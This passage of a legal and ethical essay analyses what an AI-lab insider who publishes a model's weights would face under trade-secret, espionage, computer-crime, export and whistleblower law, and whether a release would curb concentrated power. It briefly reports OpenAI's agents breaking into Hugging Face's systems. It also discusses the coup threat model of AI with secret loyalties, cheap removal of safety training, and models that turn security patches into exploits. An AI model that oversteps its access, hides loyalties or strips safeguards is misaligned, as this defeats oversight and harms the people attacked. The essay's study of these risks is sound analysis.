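Prosecutors could reply that "anyone" includes the public, and that whoever gives away a frontier model must expect businesses to profit, because it is expensive to train and useful to almost any business. But the section accepts either intent or knowledge for the injury to the owner and mentions only intent for the economic benefit, which suggests that foreseeing other people's profits is not enough. The defence seems to have the better reading, although no court has settled the question for published weights.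 A jury could still infer intent from the defendant's own words, for instance if she had written that small companies deserved a free alternative to the model.

Section 1831, the offence of economic espionage, might fit a public release better, and it carries a longer sentence of up to 15 years. It applies to anyone who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The benefit need not be economic, and the House of Representatives' report on the law mentions strategic and tactical benefits. Anyone who posts a powerful model online knows that foreign governments can download it, but courts have not tested whether that amounts to knowing that the theft will benefit one of them. In a 2006 manual, the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section interprets the offence as requiring a firm belief that it will.

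Under both sections, an attempt carries the same maximum penalty as a completed theft. An employee could therefore face prosecution even if security staff stop them before anyone downloads the file.

### The Ding case as a measure of penalties

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began taking confidential files three years later, while a Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account and in 2023 founded a company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" of an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's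 *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), but he let the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ, with *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) giving $2,500 and Business Today giving $25,000. Ding is appealing.

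Ding's motive was commercial. Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" in a June order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). This made it easy to prove the economic benefit, which would be hard to prove against a conscientious leaker. The espionage ruling may be more useful to such a leaker. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria acquitted Ding even though he found that Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". This suggests at least one judge wants firm evidence of a benefit to a foreign state, though Ding, unlike someone who publishes a model, had not made his files available to every state.

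Other insiders have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car secrets from Google as he left for Uber, got 18 months (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him the following January. An engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files, some on technology for detecting missile launches, got 46 months (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). Peter Williams, who sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, got 87 months (Justice Department, *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

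None of these people claimed to be preventing an abuse, so their sentences are only a rough guide. A judge might be more lenient with someone who sought no money. But federal sentencing guidelines tie the recommended term for theft largely to the owner's loss, and someone who publishes a model may cause a far larger loss than Ding did.

### Computer crime and state law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors used to argue that employees exceeded their access whenever they used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, so the Court held, six to three, that his improper purpose did not make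 the search a crime under the Act. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by going into files or folders that are off limits to them.

An engineer whose job includes working with a model's weights would therefore have a strong defence to this charge, even if her contract forbade her to copy them. A colleague with no right to open the folder containing the weights would not have that defence. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to make a folder off limits or whether there has to be a technical barrier. That question matters in a laboratory where many people can open files they have been told not to open.

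An employee in San Francisco who escaped both federal charges could still face state ones. *Van Buren* applies only to the federal computer crime statute, and California's own law punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or copies data without permission. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states held that this law can apply to an employee who logged in with a valid password. California's separate offence of stealing trade secrets does not require an intended economic benefit. The person need only have meant to deprive the owner of control over the secret, or to take it for her own or someone else's use.

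A gap in one law may do little to protect someone who copies code. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied the bank's trading code in 2009, and a federal jury convicted him. In 2012 an appeals court threw out the convictions. It held that the trade secrets offence did not then cover code for a system the bank never meant to sell, and that intangible code did not count as stolen goods under another statute. Congress amended the trade secrets offence that December. New York also prosecuted him, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld a conviction for copying secret scientific material.

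The ruling on stolen goods could still help someone who publishes weights, since the company keeps its own copy. However, an Illinois federal court had allowed a similar charge over computer files in 1990. The Congressional Research Service also lists wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, among the alternatives. Prosecutors would need to show a scheme to obtain property by deception to prove wire fraud.

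### Export controls

Sending controlled technology abroad without a licence can be a crime, and so can giving it to certain foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempted weights already published. In May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

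The government has since used its export powers in a more targeted way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. The action concerned models that Anthropic was offering to customers, so it does not establish what licence an employee would need before posting a weights file, but it is no longer safe to assume that frontier weights are free of export control.

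The regulations generally exempt technology that is available to the public without restriction, even if it would otherwise be controlled. Someone who posted weights might argue that publishing them put them outside the rules. The government could answer that uploading the file was itself an unlicensed export, or that the exemption protects only people who are entitled to publish. Courts have not tested this question, and a mistake would be dangerous because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

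### What the company could claim

A civil claim would be much easier to win than a criminal case. Employees of AI developers promise in writing to keep confidential information secret, and an employee who publishes weights breaks that promise whatever her reasons. The company can also sue for misappropriation of a trade secret without having to prove that she meant anyone to profit.

Under the U.S. Code, a court can award the company's actual losses, plus exemplary damages of up to twice that amount if the act was wilful and malicious. Given what a leading model costs to train, few employees could pay even a small fraction of the award. Bankruptcy might not clear the debt, because it generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury. Someone who published a model for reasons of conscience would, however, have grounds to deny malice.

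If the company finds out before the model is released, it can try to prevent the release by asking a judge to order the copy seized without warning the person who holds it. Seizure cannot undo a release that has already happened. Courts may issue such an order only in extraordinary circumstances and must hold a hearing within seven days of issuing it.

### How courts weigh copied documents

Whistleblowers often copy documents because nobody will believe them without proof. American courts tolerate this within limits, and two decisions show roughly where those limits are.

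Kathy Niswander worked for Cincinnati Insurance and had joined a lawsuit accusing it of paying women less than men. Her lawyers asked for relevant papers. She sent them confidential files on customers' claims, which had nothing to do with pay, because she thought they would help her remember how managers had retaliated against her. The company fired her. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for the company after weighing six factors:

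- how the employee obtained the documents;
- whom she gave them to;
- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her claim;
- why she handed them over;
- what the employer's privacy policy covered;
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander had obtained the files honestly and shown them only to her own lawyers. She lost mainly because the files were not evidence of what she alleged.

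Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a subsidiary of General Dynamics, of cheating the government over rights to inventions. Shortly before she lost her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of files, including trade secrets and confidential legal advice, and the company sued her for breach of contract. She argued that public policy should excuse people who gather evidence of fraud. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states did not decide whether the law allows such an exception. It held that anyone relying on the exception would have to show that taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue the claim, and that her "vast and indiscriminate" copying could not qualify.

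Someone who copied a memo ordering an abuse and gave it to her lawyer would do well under either approach, but someone who published a model's weights would do badly. The weights are among the most confidential things the company owns, they would usually prove little about anyone's conduct, and publishing them makes them available to everyone.

These tests come from civil cases and do not bind prosecutors. New Jersey's highest court had been relatively generous to an employee who copied documents for a discrimination suit, but in 2015 it let prosecutors proceed with theft and official misconduct charges against a school board clerk who had taken 367 documents for her own suit. The court noted that she could still argue at trial that she had an honest claim to the papers.

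### Why necessity usually fails

A defendant might admit the act and plead necessity, which excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm. Federal courts in the western states require her to show that she chose the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that she reasonably expected her act to avert it, and that she had no lawful alternative. In 2001 the Supreme Court questioned whether federal judges can apply the defence when Congress has not provided for it.

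The lack of a lawful alternative is usually the hardest part to prove. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about prisoners who escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court held that the defence fails if there was a reasonable, legal way to avoid the harm. An AI insider can normally go to a lawyer, a regulator, the police or a member of Congress. The possibility that they might do nothing does not help her. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the defence for protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, reasoning that citizens can always petition Congress, even if it is unlikely to agree with them.

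She would also have trouble showing that a release would avert the harm, since the company would keep its own copy of the model. A necessity defense is more plausible for a smaller act in an emergency, such as cutting a system's network connection when it is attacking a hospital and she cannot reach anyone in authority.

### The European directive

Under Europe's Whistleblower Directive, a person who meets its conditions is not liable for how she acquired or accessed her information, unless she committed a separate crime in doing so. Under the preamble, this protection can cover copying documents or taking them off the premises in breach of contract. An employee who photographs an internal memo is therefore in a stronger position than Niswander or Cafasso was, but one who hacks into a colleague's account is still subject to national criminal law.

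The directive's defence against confidentiality claims also covers trade secrets and copyright, and unlike section 1833(b) it can apply to a public disclosure. But the disclosure must be necessary to reveal a breach of law. Disclosing weights would rarely meet that requirement, and if weights did reveal a breach, a regulator could examine them privately. A European court would therefore probably refuse to protect a public release, though this too is untested.

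### Copyright and the people who download

Meta relied on copyright when it asked websites to remove LLaMA, but it is doubtful whether American copyright covers weights. The law protects original expression by human authors, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work and expense do not make something original. An automated procedure sets the weights, and no one picks any of them for its expressive value. Developers can argue that engineers shape the result by choosing the training data and designing the process. Courts have not settled the question. The program code and manuals that accompany a model are more clearly protected.

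If copyright covered weights, a company could sue everyone who copied the file, including people who did not know it was stolen, and its takedown notices would have a firm legal basis. The person who released the model could also face criminal charges, because since 1997 wilful copying on a large scale can be a crime even if nobody makes money from it.

Without copyright, the company has to rely on trade secret law. A person who receives a secret knowing that someone stole it can be liable, and a business that builds a product on leaked weights would meet the "economic benefit" requirement more easily than the leaker. But trade secret law works poorly once a secret is out, because information that everyone can get is no longer secret. Andrew Bunner was one of many people who posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs around 1999. California's highest court ruled in 2003 that free speech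 did not prevent an order against him if trade secret law justified one. The following year a lower court found that trade secret law did not justify an order, because the program had already spread widely. People who download a leaked model early are thus at greater risk than those who find it months later on a dozen sites.

### An employee who publishes the weights

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works with the weights of an unreleased model every day. She learns that her chief executive plans to use the model to break into the email accounts of officials investigating the company. She believes the officials could defend themselves if everyone had the model, so she posts the weights online with a note explaining why, and asks for no money.

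Her civil position is largely settled. The immunity in section 1833(b) does not apply, the company can dismiss her for the release, and it would very probably win claims for breach of contract and misappropriation. If she had also reported the plan to a manager or a prosecutor, the report could still be protected, but the release would not be. The necessity defence would almost certainly fail, because the plan was a crime and she could have called the police.

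The criminal charges are harder to predict. Because she was authorised to access the weights, *Van Buren* makes a federal computer charge unlikely to succeed, unless a court decides that written policies count as barriers. The federal theft charge would depend on the meaning of "economic benefit", which is untested, and her note would help her because it mentions only the officials' safety. An espionage charge would depend on what she knew about foreign governments, and an export charge on whether unauthorised publication legally counts as publication. Both questions are also untested. California's laws look like the most straightforward route for a prosecutor, although they too are untested on weights.

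She would have been far safer giving a prosecutor the messages in which the executive set out his plan. Section 1833(b) would have protected her from liability for disclosing any trade secrets in them, and the messages, unlike the weights, were evidence against him.

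## Whether releasing a model checks concentrated power

The engineer in San Francisco published her company's model because she believed officials could defend themselves against her chief executive if everyone had it. That belief would help her little in court. But some people would accept a prison sentence to stop a seizure of power, and they would want to know whether releasing a model would work.

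In this debate, concentration of power means that a few people control AI so capable that others can no longer hold them to account. Some people argue that releasing a model would prevent this. Parts of their argument are right, but those parts apply to fewer situations than they tend to assume.

### The argument for release

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar imagine that a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company or a head of state, have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They argue that three things make a coup more likely: AI systems that obey one leader whatever the order, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Publishing a model would end the exclusive access.

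Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that can break into almost any computer network. Outsiders cannot inspect the model without the laboratory's permission, and they lack the money and time to train a rival. Regulators have to take the laboratory's word for what the model can do, and potential victims cannot find out which of their defences would fail against it. If someone publishes the weights, the laboratory keeps the capability but is no longer the only one to have it. Regulators can then test the model themselves, and potential victims can use it to find and repair their weaknesses.

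The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this reasoning qualified support in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argues that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, more of them will be able to build AI nearly as good as the best, and one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits. He quotes Elon Musk, who gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI and wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agrees that openness may let more people's preferences shape the future, but he thinks some of its other political effects are more troubling.

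Businesses make a commercial version of the case. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains of AI from ending up in a few hands. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point in a newspaper article that month. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, he called it dangerous to think that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path.

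### Staff as a check, and how AI weakens it

People who want to abuse power have usually needed help. In August 1991 commanders of elite Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI removes this protection, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer needs their cooperation.

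AI companies depend on their staff in the same way. PC Gamer reported that more than 300 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic during its dispute with the US Department of War earlier in 2026. They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The possibility that the signatories will stop working is harder for executives to ignore than the letter itself.

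This check could weaken quickly if AI replaced most of the people a corrupt executive needs. Suppose each person needed has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing the plan, independently of the others. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along with it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs five people, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77%. These figures are only an illustration, because real colleagues influence one another and an executive would choose the five carefully. Choosing carefully would make the executive's position even stronger than the calculation suggests.

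The employees who signed July's open letter on pacing AI development warned that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, companies may soon no longer need the researchers who could now refuse to work on a secret project. An insider who expects this has a reason to act while she still has access.

Staff restrain an executive by refusing to work and by telling others what is happening. That is not in itself a reason for an insider to publish the model, because publishing the weights does neither, and the executive can carry on with the same machines and the same few helpers. A leak might even speed up the loss of this check, because it gives every laboratory a reason to let fewer people near its models and to hand more of the work to AI. Nobody has measured that effect, and Meta did not react that way to the LLaMA leak, though it already favoured sharing.

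### An open policy and a single leak

The industry letter is about what developers should be free to publish and contains no argument for leaks. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models. The signatories describe an economy in which cheaper open models do most everyday tasks and companies reserve frontier models for the hardest problems, and they do not ask every developer to publish its best model.

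Many of the benefits claimed for releasing a model depend on the developer's permission. A hospital or a start-up can build a service on weights that the developer has licensed, but its lawyers would probably tell it not to use weights it knew an employee had taken. The lack of a licence would not deter criminals or foreign intelligence services, so an unauthorised release reaches a worse mix of users than an authorised release of the same weights.

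Bostrom's argument also concerns a continuing policy of openness, by which he mostly means releasing code and publishing scientific ideas as promptly as is practicable, so that everyone else can keep up. He wrote before today's large language models existed and was not discussing a one-time release of a model's weights. A leak gives outsiders a single version of a model, while the laboratory's later discoveries stay secret.

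Developers can also prepare a model for publication, a step a leaked model would probably miss, but this preparation has limits. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed hacking material from the training data of its latest open model. The model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous version's 33%.

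### How far open models trail

The argument for release depends on outsiders being unable to match the secret model. Several groups have measured how long outsiders take to catch up with models that companies already sell.

For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, uses its own tests.

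The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short tasks and on a series of simulated networks that a model had to attack without help. One network imitates a company's, with about 20 computers, and takes 32 steps to overcome. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

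| Who measured | What they compared | Open model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
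| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A gap of a few months can also be substantial. The four-month gap Epoch AI found corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

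On these figures, nobody has kept a commercially available capability exclusive for much longer than three to ten months. That weakens the case for leaking a model already on sale, since the public will soon have something like it. But the comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A secret model, the kind most likely to worry an insider, could be much further ahead of public ones.

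Open models may also fail to keep up with a sudden advance. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the latest frontier models.

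A release matters most when the laboratory has a large lead and abuse of power is imminent, but outsiders would then have the least time to learn to use the model before the executive acts.

### What the weights leave behind

*Beyond the Binary* lists training data, code and weights as the main components of an advanced model and notes that developers often call a model open when they have shared only the weights. Someone who receives leaked weights can run the model and retrain it for particular purposes, but cannot repeat the work that produced it. The laboratory keeps the data, the training methods, the staff who understand them, the machines and its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback. A copy leaked earlier would not include the resulting improvements.

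Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly a leaked model would fall behind. Claude Fable 5 scored 323 on 9 June 2026. If someone had published its weights that day, by 3 December the leaked copy would have been 45 points behind Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, so the leak would have given the public a better model than it otherwise had for at most 148 days.

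Five months is enough to matter in a crisis, but it would do little against a slow accumulation of power, because the executive would have a better model before the struggle was over. An open developer could keep publishing new models, but an insider who has published one will almost certainly never have access to the next.

### One copy against thousands

Computing power is the largest thing a release leaves out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The specialised chips that run such models, called accelerators, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A group would need 13 of these 80-gigabyte accelerators to hold one copy, and some more for the working memory the model uses while it answers.

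A university department or a small company could rent that many. The laboratory might own 100,000, enough to run about 7,700 copies (100,000 divided by 13) where the small group runs one. Each copy can handle many requests at once, but this helps both sides equally, so the laboratory can still do about 7,700 times as much with the same model.

Fewer people can run larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, it fills 35 accelerators, so a group that could just afford to run the trillion-parameter model would have to compress this one to run it. The owner of 100,000 accelerators could run about 2,850 copies.

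Some 7,700 small groups with one copy each would have as many copies in total as the laboratory, but the laboratory could put all its copies to work on one plan. The groups would not act together, because they would have different aims and mostly not know of one another. Few of them would be thinking about the executive.

By contrast, a foreign government or a large technology company with 100,000 accelerators of its own would become the laboratory's equal as soon as it had the file. Bostrom predicted this pattern, arguing that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more and influence over AI follows existing wealth and political power more closely. Someone might reasonably prefer that to control by a single company, but it is still far from giving AI to everyone. The industry letter's signatories seem to recognise the problem, since they also ask policymakers to give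 start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to pay for shared datasets and tools.

Bostrom also describes a case in which openness could help a small group take over. When groups keep their discoveries secret, each has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups a more than proportional advantage. In an open field, everyone starts from the same knowledge, and the winner may be whoever adds the last missing idea. If that idea made AI vastly more capable on hardware that people already owned, a handful of researchers could overtake everyone. This looks less likely than it may have in 2017, because progress in large language models has depended heavily on computing power, but AI that invents better training methods could change that.

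### When one copy is enough

Some tasks do not need thousands of copies. A researcher needs only one copy to study how a model behaves, and AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research require the weights. Inspection could reveal that a company had lied about what its model can do. It might also uncover a secret loyalty, although a careful plotter would hide that well. But a regulator or an evaluator can inspect a model without anyone publishing it.

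One copy can also be useful for defence. Suppose the laboratory's 7,700 copies can all exploit the same flaw in a widely used email program. A defender with one copy needs to find that flaw only once, and the repair then protects everyone who installs it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

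Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at the nonprofit SaferAI, told the same outlet that this was overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. The defender also has to find every serious flaw, while the attacker needs only one that remains. The number of copies matters here too, because thousands can search more code than one.

One copy is enough for criminals too. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such corrections into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders learn nothing new from these attacks, because the repair has already been written, but attackers can use them against anyone still waiting for the update.

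### Safeguards and the people who would remove them

A leaked model comes without its developer's filters, and anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing requests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 resisted some attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models. It added that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

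Removing the refusals can be cheap. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. A model with a trillion parameters would cost more to retrain, but once one person has done it and shared the altered version, others can download it without paying that cost.

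Releasing a model gives criminals a capability they could not previously buy. They lack the laboratory's computing power, but to commit fraud or extortion they only need to outmatch their victims. Rival states gain more, because they have the computers to run many copies, the engineers to improve the model, and no reason to respect an American company's trade secrets. An insider who releases a model to stop an executive from dominating a country may therefore strengthen an authoritarian government abroad.

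### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the industry letter in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

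His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it to achieve permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the model, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security ministry. He would rather limit China's access to powerful chips and stop companies from using American models' answers to train other models on an industrial scale, a practice called distillation. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not all the way. Releasing the weights of a frontier model would give them that model's capabilities at once.

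His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will pursue the wrong aims. He thinks open weights may increase this risk because developers lose control of them. He disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

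The biological example is the hardest for supporters of release to answer. Even if a million people can run the model, they cannot vaccinate a population faster than factories and clinics allow. The argument is less decisive for hacking, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. It does not apply to a model with no dangerous abilities, but such a model is also unlikely to help an executive seize power.

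Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells access to closed models, but his opponents have interests too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Google and OpenAI signed it, although Axios notes that they still depend on closed models, as Anthropic does. These interests don't settle the argument about viruses, which depends on the biology.

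His statement mostly does not address the insider's main worry. The two fears he describes are about foreign governments, criminals and badly behaved models, not the leaders of an American laboratory. Pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities would not reveal what a chief executive planned to do with a model that passed them, or with one the company never released.

### What happens to a careful laboratory

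A leak also affects laboratories that are behaving well. Bostrom's main concern about openness is that it narrows the gap between developers racing to build advanced AI. In his example, making a system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one that is level with its rivals has to choose between safety and the lead. Among many rivals, at least one will probably skip the safety work. The same applies to precautions that make a model slower or less capable.

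By this reasoning, a lead is sometimes worth protecting, even for people who distrust the leader. Open models trail by roughly three to ten months, so a leader that needed six months for safety work would already have little time to spare, and a leak that let every competitor catch up would leave it none. This will not persuade an insider who believes her laboratory is using its lead to prepare an abuse. But her colleagues may believe the same lead gives them time for safety work, and outsiders would have trouble telling who is right.

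Bostrom is skeptical of the hope that many AI systems, controlled by many different people, would keep one another in check. If the systems are copies of one model, or slight variations on it, they may all have the same flaw. A shared flaw is especially likely after a leak, because everyone starts from the same file, including any hidden loyalty in it.

### When a release would spread power

Releasing a model spreads power if other people can use it to stop its original owners from doing something. If they can run the model but the owners remain just as free to act, the release has spread only the capability. Which of these happens depends largely on what gives the owners their advantage.

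If an executive's advantage is knowledge that others lack, releasing the model might remove it. An executive who relies on a few flaws in other people's software that nobody else has found can no longer use them once someone repairs them, and more computing power will not bring them back. For this to work, defenders need the skill to use the model at once, repairs have to reach users before criminals can exploit the flaws, and the executive must not have a better model almost ready.

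Releasing a model does almost nothing to check power that comes from scale. An executive who wants to read a whole country's messages or run thousands of automated researchers needs many machines, and citizens who each have one copy of the model cannot interfere with those machines. A release also does almost nothing to check power that comes from where the model is already in use. If government offices already run on a model that secretly obeys one person, publishing its weights will not remove it from those offices.

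A release would also check the owners' power more effectively if several independent organisations had large amounts of computing power and wanted to oppose the owners. Rival laboratories and foreign governments both fit that description, but a lawsuit could keep the laboratories from using the leaked model and would not stop the governments. Much of the power that a leak took from one company would therefore probably go to states, including some that already abuse their power.

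The engineer who feared for the officials' email had a case near the favourable end of this range, because her chief executive's plan depended on breaking into particular accounts. But the company that ran the email service could have protected the officials better than they could themselves, and it would have needed a warning or access to the model, not a public download. Anthropic took that approach with Mythos. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise recommend that developers share strong capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them alone. Bostrom favours partial openness, with outsiders helping with safety work and supervising an organisation's plans and goals.

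The best remaining argument for acting without permission is that an executive planning to seize power would refuse all of these arrangements. This justifies sending the model, or preferably evidence of the plan, to someone who can use it for defence. To justify publishing the weights, an insider would also have to show that attackers would gain little from them. That is hard to show, because a model that can find the flaws in an email service can usually exploit them too.

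## When one person may decide to release

Even if the engineer in San Francisco could show that publishing her company's model would keep her chief executive out of officials' email, she would still have to ask whether the decision was hers to make. Most of the people it would affect would not know that anyone was making it.

Philosophers have proposed several tests for when an employee may reveal an employer's secrets. They had unsafe products and military documents in mind, not model weights, so it helps to try each test on both of her options. She could disclose the executive's messages to a prosecutor or, if that failed, to a reporter, or she could post the weights.

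### Preventing serious harm

In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes a rule of thumb that the business ethicist Richard De George proposed for engineers in large companies. They may go public with information about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, if they have told their superiors, and if they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. They must go public if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

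The planned break-ins are serious enough. Exhausting the internal channels could be a mistake, since someone might warn the executive. However, TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, publishes a version of the conditions that requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and the whistleblower's own safety. The messages are documented evidence, and officials who know about the plan can protect their accounts and start an investigation. So the engineer may disclose the messages, and she is probably obliged to.

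If De George's rule covered weights as well as information, a release would meet the conditions for permission just as easily, because none of them concerns the harm the act itself might do. That omission is a serious problem for a model release, though a minor one for a safety warning. A release would fail the conditions he requires only for an obligation, because the weights do not document the plan and there is no strong evidence that publishing them would defeat it. Anyone who adapts his rule to releases should require both kinds of evidence before permitting one, and should also compare the harm it would prevent with the harm it would make possible.

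### Dissent, loyalty and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok put more weight on what employees owe to the people around them. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), she described whistleblowers as sounding an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuse that threatens the public. In her analysis, they have a duty to get the facts right because they are dissenting, to try the alternatives first because they are breaking a loyalty to colleagues, and to be fair to the people they name because they are accusing them.

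The engineer can meet these duties when she hands over the messages. She can check that they are genuine, leave out colleagues who had no part in the plan, and let the executive respond to the accusation. Releasing the model betrays everyone who built it, including the many who did nothing wrong, without accusing anyone. She could attach a note explaining the plot, but the note would be the whistleblowing, and she could publish it without releasing the model.

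### Complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the harm-prevention view does not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists Davis's three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers usually suffer heavily for doing what the view treats as ordinary decency. Many of them expose wrongs that threaten no one's safety, and many speak too late to prevent anything. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer whose testimony about the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* came after it had broken apart and killed its crew.

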